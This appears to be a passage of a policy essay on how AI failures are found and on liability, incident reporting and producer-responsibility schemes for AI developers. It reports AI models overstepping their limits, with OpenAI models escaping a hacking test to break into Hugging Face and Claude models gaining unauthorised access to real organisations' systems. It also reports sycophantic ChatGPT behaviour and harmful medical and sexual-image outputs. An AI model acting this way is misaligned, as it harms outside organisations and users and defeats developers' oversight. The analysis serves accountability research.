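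In several of these cases, someone noticed a problem before the main harm occurred. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway because its other results looked good. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let testers' concerns like these block a launch.

xAI had an even clearer warning. In August 2025 a group of civil society organisations wrote that the company was one small step away from releasing a torrent of fake sexual images of real people. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that signed the letter, told Reuters that this was "basically what's played out". When reporters first asked about sexualised images of children, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies".

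The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, and that the weekly number rose steadily until his death. If so, the company had already paid for technology that detected signs he was in danger. A flag on a user's message does not establish that the chatbot answered badly, but a person could have checked by reading the conversation.

OpenAI also had an early alert before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were taking a hacking test when they escaped the test environment. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had reported suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

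More searching would not have helped much in these cases unless the companies had also changed how they handled warnings. Deciding which warnings to act on is hard because most are false alarms, and a company that stopped for every uneasy tester would release very little. Still, money spent following up warnings may sometimes prevent more harm than the same amount spent finding new ones.

### What developers and government testers find

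Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to the programmer Simon Willison, it announced the attack on July 16, 2026, without knowing whose model was behind it, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that the models were its own. SiliconANGLE reports that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and begun its own investigation by the time OpenAI made contact. Hugging Face therefore paid for much of the discovery, even though OpenAI had created the risk.

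OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which began on July 23. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It managed to reach two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the access, and they might never have learned of it without Anthropic's search.

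The first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to review the incidents, and they revealed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

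The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that such knowledge is very expensive, and that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. Few other developers could run a search of that size. But the first search, which was about 3,400 times smaller, found three of the four incidents within a day. A developer that knows what to look for can learn a great deal cheaply, though it costs much more to be confident that nothing else remains.

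Developers can also measure how common a problem is among their users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 1,500 per million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the news station Denver7 reported. The estimate measures distress among users, not bad answers, but OpenAI can use it to decide where to look. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) adds that changes made with more than 170 mental health experts cut the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. No user could have calculated either figure. OpenAI published the 2025 report two months after the Raines sued.

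Developers also miss failures in their own systems. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards against help with biological and chemical weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes the details from Anthropic's own risk report. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so the company's usual records did not show the problem. The contractors would have had little reason to notice it either, since an answer that a filter should have blocked looks like any other answer.

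The UK AI Security Institute made the only government discovery in the table. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on August 4 the institute reported a series of unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a hacking test, without the usual safeguards. The test found dangerous behaviour that matters to Anthropic and its customers, but it also exposed outsiders to it.

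### What incident databases collect

An incident database is a public record of harmful events involving AI. Most entries come from news reports, so these databases mainly organise failures that others have already found.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of this kind. One entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), has a summary written by AI and gives the same totals as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, about three million images, including 23,000 of minors. It is dated January 23, three weeks after the Reuters report and a day after the New York Times published its analysis. Such an entry is useful to researchers comparing incidents and companies looking for known problems to test for, but this one came too late to warn the victims.

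The same method misses failures that the press never hears about. A news-based database could not have listed Anthropic's April break-ins until the company announced them on July 30, and it would have had nothing on the contractor platforms for at least the 11 months that the filters were off. Routine mistakes and failures in languages with few speakers probably get less coverage than failures involving famous companies or shocking pictures. Nor can researchers calculate a failure rate from such a database, because it doesn't record the conversations that went well.

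### How much do voluntary reports miss?

Drug safety gives a sense of how many failures can go unreported. Regulators rely partly on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects of medicines already on sale. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Hazell and Shakir, covered 37 studies from 12 countries. It compared the side effects those studies found through intensive data collection with the ones reported to the official system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results fell between 82% and 98%.

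At the median underreporting rate of 94%, a regulator receives about one report for every 17 side effects. The spread matters as much as the median, because a hundred reports would represent about 560 side effects at a rate of 82%, but 5,000 at 98%. Without knowing the rate, nobody can estimate the amount of harm from the number of reports.

Most serious side effects also went unreported. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it was 95% even for serious ones. In nineteen studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

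People under-report partly because they do not know how to report or do not see the point. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. A review of 21 studies found that many patients were unaware of reporting systems or confused by them, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*. Patients who did report often wanted to spare others the same experience.

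Reports of AI failures are lost at much the same steps as reports about drugs, although the 94% figure does not apply to AI. A user has to notice the harm, suspect the product, find out where to report it and make the effort to do so. AI users are worse off in some respects, because a drug has a name on the packet and a regulator that collects reports about it, while a patient on the pharmacy's website may not know which company's model wrote the answer.

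AI developers have one large advantage over drug makers, because their systems can record each conversation. A developer could measure what share of serious errors users fail to report, much as the drug studies did. For example, it might ask pharmacists to read a random sample of conversations about medicines, count the serious errors, and check how many of those errors users had reported. The main obstacles are the pharmacists' wages and the users' privacy.

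### Why the public record favours outside finders

Outsiders who find a failure often make it public, because a newspaper needs a story, a campaign group needs attention and a family that sues has to state its claims in court. A developer has more reason to fix the failure quietly. Published cases therefore overstate the share of failures that outsiders find.

If developers publish a smaller share of the failures they find than outsiders do, the public record could greatly overstate the share outsiders find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers find 80 out of 100 serious failures and publish 4, while outsiders find the other 20 and publish 10. Outsiders would then account for 71% of the published failures, though they found only 20% of the total. Nobody outside the companies has the real numbers.

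*Side effects are under-reported in peer reviewed journals* (Wise, 2016) describes a review of 28 studies that compared published articles on drug trials with unpublished documents about the same trials. A median of 95% of the unpublished documents contained information on harmful events, but only 46% of the published ones did, so journal readers often could not see this information. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether an AI company has softened or withheld negative findings.

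Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the 2026 break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. They support a bill in Congress that would license independent verifiers, so they have a cause to promote. Their claim holds for Anthropic's disclosure, since the victims had noticed nothing. It is too strong for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, though it did not yet know which model was responsible.

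Some outside discoveries are also missing from the record, as when the nurse corrects the Swahili advice and tells nobody else. These omissions probably don't balance out the discoveries that companies leave unreported, and probably nobody could tell if they did. Anthropic now plans to publish regularly what it learns about its models' behaviour. That would add some in-house discoveries to the record, but the company would choose which ones by its own criteria.

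## Does liability make developers search harder?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When deciding how much to search, the developer in the running example counts the 10 it gains if the system works but ignores the 90 that its rival and the public together gain. If a court made it pay that 90 whenever the system failed, it would have as much reason to find the warfarin error as all three parties combined. Courts often award far less than the full harm, and the gap is probably largest for failures that victims can't notice or trace.

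### The least-cost avoider

The developer could have prevented the overdose by testing its model in Swahili, the pharmacy by testing its chatbot, and the patient by phoning a pharmacist. Economists who study law often recommend placing the loss on the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply, called the least-cost avoider. The idea goes back to Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*.

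Varian calculates that under total effort, where everyone's searching adds up, the party that can prevent failures at the lowest cost should pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. The developer's expected payoff is then 10*P* − 90(1 − *P*) − *x*, and it keeps searching until 100e⁻ˣ = 1. Its search rises from 2.30 to 4.61 units, and the chance of failure falls from 10% to 1%. The developer expects to pay only 0.9 in fines but spends 2.3 more on searching, so the extra search accounts for most of its cost from liability.

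Varian's printed formula mistakenly adds the fine to the payoff instead of subtracting it. Under the formula as printed, the developer would receive 90 for every failure and would not search at all. The condition Varian derives from the formula is nevertheless correct for a fine.

The money can instead go to the victims as damages. This keeps the developer's incentive the same, but Varian points out that people who expect full compensation have no reason to take care, and that overly generous payments might even tempt some to get hurt. However, damages give victims a reason to come forward, whereas the patient would have no reason to report the warfarin advice if the developer paid a fine to the state.

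It makes more sense to charge a party that can find and hire good searchers than to charge the searchers themselves, who may be unable to pay for the losses. The Swahili-speaking pharmacists, for example, could search at half the developer's cost but could never pay for the public's losses. A developer that bears those losses and can hire the pharmacists will buy the full 5.30 units of search from them.

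Charging one party also fails in the weakest-link case, where both the developer and the pharmacy must check their parts. If the developer had to cover all losses, including the pharmacy's, the pharmacy would have no reason to check anything, and its neglect would waste the developer's work. Varian's solution is a standard of due care, under which a company that searches too little must pay everyone else's losses. In the example, the standard is 3.91 units of search for each company. If the developer meets it, the pharmacy does best by meeting it too, even though its own stake is only 4.

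### Strict liability and negligence

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than the court requires, a standard called due care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) shows that both rules can produce the right amount of care. If the court in the total-effort example sets due care at 4.61 units, the developer will do exactly that much to avoid the charge of 90. The developer bears the remaining 1% chance of failure under strict liability, while everyone else bears it under negligence.

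A court has to determine much more under negligence than under strict liability. Besides establishing the harm and its cause, it has to work out how much searching was worthwhile and how much the developer did. If the court set due care at 3 units of searching because other developers do about that much, the developer would stop there and the chance of failure would be 5%.

Shavell adds that negligence gives too little incentive to do anything that courts struggle to include in the standard of care, such as research. Looking for unknown failures is a kind of research. A court can check whether a developer ran the usual medical tests, but it would have trouble deciding whether a careful developer would have thought to test Swahili questions about missed warfarin doses. Courts can also demand too much, since a failure may look obvious once someone has found it. Companies that fear such mistakes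 may take too much care.

Strict liability avoids these questions, but a developer can also reduce the damages it pays by restricting a service instead of testing it. A developer that expects claims from Swahili speakers might block medical questions in Swahili instead of paying pharmacists to test the answers. Blocking them would be right if the service did more harm than good. But the developer earns only part of what a useful answer is worth to a patient, so it might block the questions even if the service did more good than harm.

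### Why developers may pay too little

A company can't pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it has a fairly small effect when the shortfall is moderate. If the developer could pay only 40 of the 90, it would still search 3.91 units. The chance of failure would be 2% instead of 1%, and society would keep about 95% of the possible improvement in net benefit. The problem is much worse for catastrophes. If liability for 1,000 deaths would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to prevent 100,000 deaths. Shavell lists minimum asset requirements and safety regulation among the possible remedies.

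Victims who never claim may weaken the incentive more often. If only one in ten harms led to a successful claim, the expected charge would fall from 90 to 9, and the developer would stop searching at 2.94 units, leaving a 5.3% chance of failure. Courts could in theory correct this by multiplying damages by ten, but they rarely know what share of victims have claimed, and if nobody claims there are no damages to multiply.

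Going to court is also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches victims. Someone who loses $200 because of a chatbot's bad advice is unlikely to sue alone, even if the developer could have prevented the error for $2.

The victim then has to prove that the chatbot's advice caused the harm. Suppose that 3 in 100 warfarin patients would bleed anyway, and that the advice raises this to 4. Nobody can tell which of the four the advice harmed. For each of them, the chance that the advice caused the bleed is only 25%, so none can show that it was more likely than not the cause, and the developer would pay nothing.

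If the pharmacy had instructed the chatbot to keep answers short, the developer could argue that the pharmacy had removed a warning the model would otherwise have given. Someone would have to test the model with and without that instruction to settle the point.

### What if the developer never looked?

How far the fear of a damaging record discourages a developer from searching depends on the liability rule.

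| Rule | Never looked | Looked but missed the failure | Found it and did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Pays for the harm | Pays for the harm | Pays for the harm, perhaps with extra damages as punishment |
| Negligence | Pays if a careful developer would have looked | Pays if the search was careless | Almost certainly pays |
| Duty to test | Breaks the rule even if nobody is hurt | Complies if it ran the required tests | Depends on whether the rule also requires repairs |

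Under strict liability, a developer is liable even for errors it didn't know about, and one that finds the warfarin error can at least prevent further claims. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise two analyses from 1992 which found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about their risks. The analyses disagreed about negligence, with one finding that it encourages too much investigation and the other that its effect depends on details such as whether the court counts a failure to investigate as carelessness. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that once companies can buy insurance, they can be better off not knowing their risks under either rule.

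Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, conclude that companies investigate more when they may keep bad news to themselves than when they must disclose it, both without liability and under negligence. Under strict liability, disclosure rules make no difference in their model. This suggests combining compulsory reporting with strict liability. The model probably overstates the benefits of that combination, though, because money can't fully compensate for a death, so customers would still avoid a product they knew could kill them.

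In lawsuits, a company's knowledge of a defect can matter even under strict liability. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* describes a wrongful-death suit in which parents base a strict liability claim on the allegation that the company knew its software was defective.

A legal duty to test prevents developers from choosing not to look for failures. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would require certain chatbots to pass a state-supervised safety evaluation before deployment. The evaluation would cover at least five kinds of foreseeable harm to children, including self-harm and emotional dependency. A duty like this works well for dangers that lawmakers can list in advance, but it does little to catch the warfarin error unless someone has already listed it.

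### Who paid for disputed cash withdrawals?

Banks in the United States and Britain had different liability for disputed cash-machine withdrawals. An American bank had to refund the customer or show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks could generally refuse a refund by insisting that their systems were secure, so the customer had to be mistaken or lying. British customers therefore bore many of the losses that banks bore in the United States.

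Anderson and Moore report in *The Economics of Information Security* that British banks spent more on security than the American banks, contrary to what one might expect, and also suffered more fraud. Their explanation is that British bank staff knew nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became lazy and careless.

The comparison suggests that liability can change what a company does with complaints, even if it does not increase the security budget. That matters for AI because several companies in the cases above did not act on warnings they had. But this is one comparison between two countries whose banks differed in other ways, and Anderson and Moore give no figures for spending or fraud. Finding an unknown AI failure is also a rather different problem, because a patient can't see that a dose is wrong the way a bank customer could see £50 missing from a statement.

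### Europe's new rules

The American banks had to prove their case, and new European rules will similarly shift some of the burden of proof to developers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies from December 9, 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. Developers replace their models so often that the new rules will probably soon cover most leading systems.

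The directive counts software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show that the company was careless. This puts the directive somewhere between strict liability and negligence. The harder it is to prove a defect, the more often victims will lose, as they would under negligence.

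Suppose the pharmacy chain were French and launched its chatbot in 2027. Putting its own name on the chatbot would probably make the chain a manufacturer legally, while the developer would be the manufacturer of a component. If the fault was in the model, a patient could claim full damages from either company. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the fault lay in the pharmacy's design or instructions. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money.

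The rule on updates does most to encourage searching after release. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software still under its control or from a missing safety update. A developer that runs its model on its own servers therefore has a reason to keep looking for failures as long as people use the model.

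A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. A developer that never tested in Swahili could hardly use this defence, because asking a few questions in Swahili and having a pharmacist check the answers would have revealed the error. A member state may exclude the defence for all products if its law already does so. Otherwise, it may exclude the defence only for particular kinds of product.

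Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. But the disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has, so a developer that never tested its product has no unfavorable test results to disclose.

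Some failures fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool would have to use other laws. Hugging Face would too, both because it is a company and because the break-in happened during a test. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing.

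The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, wrote that it would have given victims better access to evidence and let courts presume a link between a company's fault and the damage. They considered this too weak for unpredictable AI systems and argued for moving towards strict liability.

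The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and that one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Stanciuc adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

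### American lawsuits and bills

The United States relies mainly on state law. As of April 2026, no federal law defined who was responsible for an AI disaster, according to Love's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) argues that courts are also unsure whether AI models are products, so victims don't know whether they can use product liability law.

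The epilepsy lawsuit could help show whether liability makes developers search harder for failures. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that Bowen Wan's parents are bringing product liability claims. They say their daughter cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero with ChatGPT's help. Law360 reports that they also allege ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. No court has yet tested the claim that the taper contributed to her death.

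The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue the developers and deployers of AI systems. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says that individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue, even over harm that occurred before the bill became law. Suits by attorneys general could help where each victim's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. The bill's text on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it covers losses that the European directive leaves out. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

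State legislators have also proposed liability rules for AI. Maryland's *House Bill 712* (2026) would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, and would let victims sue the deployer instead in some circumstances. Vermont's *H.792* (2026) defines a product's design to include unexpected skills or behaviours, which would make it harder for a developer to argue that a surprising failure was not part of the design.

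In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a more detailed model bill for states, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid that status only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning and written instructions like the pharmacy's would not count as such an alteration. The bill would also void contracts that make deployers cover the developer's liability, so the developer could not pass its losses to the pharmacy.

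This bill is more direct than the European directive about developers that did not look for failures. When deciding whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether testing before release was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. This includes testing for any high-risk field, presumably including medicine, where the developer could foresee people using the model. The developer would also have to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume that they would have counted against it. A developer would therefore gain less by skipping tests or not recording the results. But the court would still have to decide what testing was reasonable, such as whether a careful developer would have tested the model in Swahili.

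A second model bill, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), applies strict liability to the largest harms. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion in property damage, counting everything one developer's models cause within 12 months. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure also qualifies. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and deployers and users would be exempt from liability under the bill.

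The warfarin error could reach that threshold if a popular chatbot repeated it to enough patients, but someone would first have to trace hundreds of separate bleeding cases to the same advice. The bill does not require developers to hold insurance or minimum assets, so victims of a very large disaster could still go uncompensated.

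## What would extended producer responsibility ask of AI developers?

Extended producer responsibility makes a company pay for, or carry out, the handling of its products after sale. Unlike liability, it applies without anyone having to sue and prove harm. Governments use it mainly for waste, for example by requiring battery makers to finance the collection and recycling of old batteries. An AI version would require developers to keep looking for failures after release, deal with the reports they receive and help pay for outside searches. Nobody appears to have developed such a scheme for AI failures, so it has to be built by analogy with existing ones.

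### A policy designed for waste

Thomas Lindhqvist and Karl Lidgren proposed extended producer responsibility in a 1990 report to Sweden's environment ministry. At the time, towns had to dispose of whatever manufacturers chose to sell. Lindhqvist's dissertation, *Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production* (2000), gives the example of glass beer bottles with ceramic tops, which spoiled glass recycling. Recyclers bore the cost of the ceramic, but only the bottle makers could remove it. Patients and pharmacies are in a similar position when a developer releases a model that gives bad medical advice in Swahili.

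Lindhqvist distinguishes several forms of responsibility. A producer with physical responsibility handles the old products, one with economic responsibility pays for the handling, and one with liability pays for proven damage. For AI developers, these correspond roughly to searching for a failure, paying for the search and bearing the loss. Another form, informative responsibility, requires the producer to tell others about the product's properties.

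Physical and economic responsibility can fall on different parties. The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2024) distinguishes financial schemes, in which public authorities collect the waste and recover the cost from producers, from operational schemes, in which producers organise the collection themselves. Lindhqvist favours giving producers both responsibilities, because a company that pays for a system and controls it has a reason to run it efficiently. That argument is weaker for AI. Anyone can see when a company has stopped collecting bottles, but if a developer cuts costs by searching badly for failures, outsiders may not be able to tell it from a developer with a safe model.

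Producers can meet their duties individually or together. If each handles only its own products, a company that makes them easier to recycle keeps the savings. But sending a separate lorry for each brand is expensive, so most producers join a collective organisation that charges its members and hires recyclers. Collective schemes can also deal with orphan products, whose makers have left the market or gone bankrupt. However, a company in a collective scheme may pay the same fee however easy its products are to recycle.

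Some schemes therefore charge higher fees for packaging that is harder to recycle. The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2016) lists Belgian packaging fees of about 2 euro cents per kilogram for glass and 41 cents for mixed materials that recyclers can't recover. France's scheme adds 50% to the fee for packaging with parts that complicate recycling, such as ceramic caps.

### Did it change products or only pay for collection?

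Extended producer responsibility has done more to raise money and recycling rates than to change products. In *Planning the Funeral at the Birth*, Sachs (2006) argued that it could, in theory, dramatically change how companies make things. In its 2016 guidance, the OECD counted about 400 schemes worldwide and concluded that they had contributed to better design in some countries and industries but had rarely been enough to trigger it.

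The effect of the fees is hard to isolate because companies also make packaging lighter to save on materials and transport. The OECD cites interviews in which electronics manufacturers stressed the policy's importance, but it also cites a review by Margaret Walls, who found that most of the design changes people credited to the policy were already well under way. Some changes came from producers talking to each other. Japanese drinks companies, for instance, agreed to stop using green plastic for green tea bottles because it discoloured the recycled material.

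Erdmann and Walkowitz (2025), in *Testing Eco-Modulation Policy Incentives*, describe one attempt to measure the effect, which found a small reduction in packaging waste across 25 European countries between 1998 and 2015. They also ran an experiment in which 377 industry professionals played managers choosing a product design. The designs came in three levels of sustainability and three weights, and the more sustainable ones earned less profit. The choices had real consequences because they determined the researchers' purchases of carbon certificates.

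Weight-based fees mainly led participants to choose lighter products, whereas fees linked to sustainability led them to choose more sustainable ones. The sustainability-linked fees also brought in less money, which could leave a real fund short. All the fees displaced some voluntary effort by participants with strong environmental values.

Results outside the laboratory may be weaker. Heffernan (2023), in *Lessons from France*, reports that speakers at a campaign group's webinar thought France's design-linked fees had not had the desired effect. They wanted less packaging, which is a more demanding goal than recyclable packaging. Still, companies in the experiment improved whatever the fee measured, so a fee on confirmed AI failures might reduce confirmations rather than failures.

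### How sellers avoid the fees

Companies can also avoid the fees by never registering. *Extended Producer Responsibility (EPR) and the Impact of Online Sales* (Hilton, Sherrington and colleagues, 2019) describes online sellers that ship electronics to countries where they have no office or legal entity. It estimates that this free riding amounts to 5% to 10% of the value of the electronics market in OECD countries, but calls the figure speculative because no hard data exist. Eunomia, the consultancy that worked on the study, estimates that 460,000 to 920,000 tonnes of goods escape the schemes each year.

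Many of these sellers don't know the rules. Others know them but expect no penalty, since tracking thousands of foreign sellers is expensive. Even some of the largest online platforms had not registered everywhere they should have. The OECD's 2024 paper reports that compulsory schemes work better than voluntary ones, partly because they have less free riding. It also reports that South Africa made its scheme compulsory in 2021 after voluntary efforts raised too little money.

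### Six duties after release

Extended producer responsibility would give AI developers six duties: monitoring, accepting reports, investigating, repairing, notifying and funding outside searches for failures. In the pharmacy case, the developer would begin by having pharmacists check the advice in a sample of medical conversations in every language it serves. It would also need a reporting channel that a nurse could use without knowing which company made the model.

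Sweden faced a similar problem with old appliances, which customers do not always return to the shop that sold them. A government commission proposed requiring a shop that sells a dishwasher to accept an old one of any brand. The pharmacy could likewise accept every complaint about its chatbot and pass on those that concern the model.

The developer would then have to investigate the error with the pharmacy by a deadline. Repairing the error might mean correcting the model or, until that is possible, sending questions about missed doses to a human pharmacist. The developer would also notify other businesses using the model, and rival developers if their models might fail in the same way. It would pay into a fund for outside searches. The fund could hire the Swahili-speaking pharmacists, who search for failures at half the developer's cost.

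A developer could spend a lot on the first five duties and still miss the warfarin error if none of its staff think to look for it. The sixth duty brings in other people who might think to check. A fund of $100 million a year would have a larger budget than the UK AI Security Institute.

Regulators would have trouble setting targets for the fund. A recycling law can require companies to recover 70% of the bottles they sell, because somebody can count the bottles. Regulators can't set a similar target for finding AI failures, because nobody knows how many there are. Targets would have to cover things like how many conversations are checked in each language and how long it takes to answer reports.

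### What the law already requires

European law already contains several of these duties. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime and to report serious incidents. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules on which these duties depend. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

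The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products, comes closest to imposing all of these duties. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to test their products regularly, provide a contact address for reports, fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in somebody else's component must tell whoever maintains it. However, the act deals only with security vulnerabilities, and it excludes many services that people use entirely through a website.

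California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models. The reporting duties in both laws focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make weapons or escaping its developer's control.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Start of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
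| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting; severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | September 2026 |
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York | Safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |

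If the pharmacy chain were French and a patient bled badly after following the advice to take two tablets, the case could count as a serious incident under the AI Act. There would be no incident to report if a tester found the advice before any patient followed it, even though that is the better time to find it. Reporting deadlines start only when a company learns of a problem. Monitoring duties partly make up for this, but none of these laws collects money to pay outsiders to search for failures.

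### Splitting a $100 million bill

Suppose three developers must share the cost of a $100 million fund. Developer A has 60% of their combined revenue and 10% of the confirmed failures, B has 30% of each, and C has 10% of the revenue and 60% of the failures. A handles 50% of all conversations, B 30% and C 20%.

| Basis for the fee | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $60m | $30m | $10m |
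| Confirmed failures | $10m | $30m | $60m |
| Half revenue, half confirmed failures | $35m | $30m | $35m |
| Usage | $50m | $30m | $20m |
| Usage, with a 30% discount for B and C | $58.8m | $24.7m | $16.5m |
| Usage × failure rate in independent tests | $33.3m | $40m | $26.7m |

A fee on revenue is easy to calculate and doesn't discourage searching, but it doesn't reward developers for making their models safer. A fee on confirmed failures would charge C six times as much as A. C may have the worst model, but if it just has the best search team, the fee would penalize it for searching well.

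The fee could greatly affect C's behaviour. Suppose the shares represent 200 confirmed failures, 120 of which C found in its own model. If C had searched less and confirmed only 60, its bill would have fallen from $60 million to $42.9 million, and A and B would have paid the difference. C would also have saved the cost of searching. Like the legal risk of knowing about a failure, the fee would raise the cost of each discovery for the company that makes it.

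Waste fees largely avoid this problem because a recycling plant can weigh bottles without the brewer's cooperation. AI failures, however, can't be counted until somebody finds them.

The closest equivalent to weighing would be to have the fund's own testers check random samples of each developer's conversations. Suppose they find 20 serious errors per million conversations for A and 40 each for B and C. Multiplying these rates by usage gives the last row of the table. A developer could reduce this bill by repairing failures, but not by searching less. The human evaluation costs in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* imply $5 per conversation, so checking a million conversations from each developer would cost $15 million, or 15% of the fund. Even then, A's count of 20 would be uncertain by about a fifth. The testers would also need access to private conversations, so the sampling would require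 strict privacy rules.

A usage fee with a discount for disclosure would be cheaper to run. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) discusses other economists' proposal to tax the text that AI companies sell, in order to raise revenue and discourage waste. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day that the paper cites for OpenAI, a fee of a hundredth of a cent per prompt would raise about $91 million a year.

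In the table, B and C qualify for the discount and A does not. The discount alone would leave the fund $15 million short, a problem Erdmann and Walkowitz also found with design-linked fees. The rate therefore rises for everybody until the total is $100 million again. If B discloses, C saves about $5.5 million by disclosing too. That might not be enough if C expects lawsuits or bad publicity.

Developers could earn the discount by publishing every serious failure they confirm, answering outside reports on time and letting the fund inspect their records. The discount should not depend on how many failures they disclose, or they would split one fault into several reports. A developer could still avoid confirming the most serious failures it suspects, so the fund would need to run some tests of its own.

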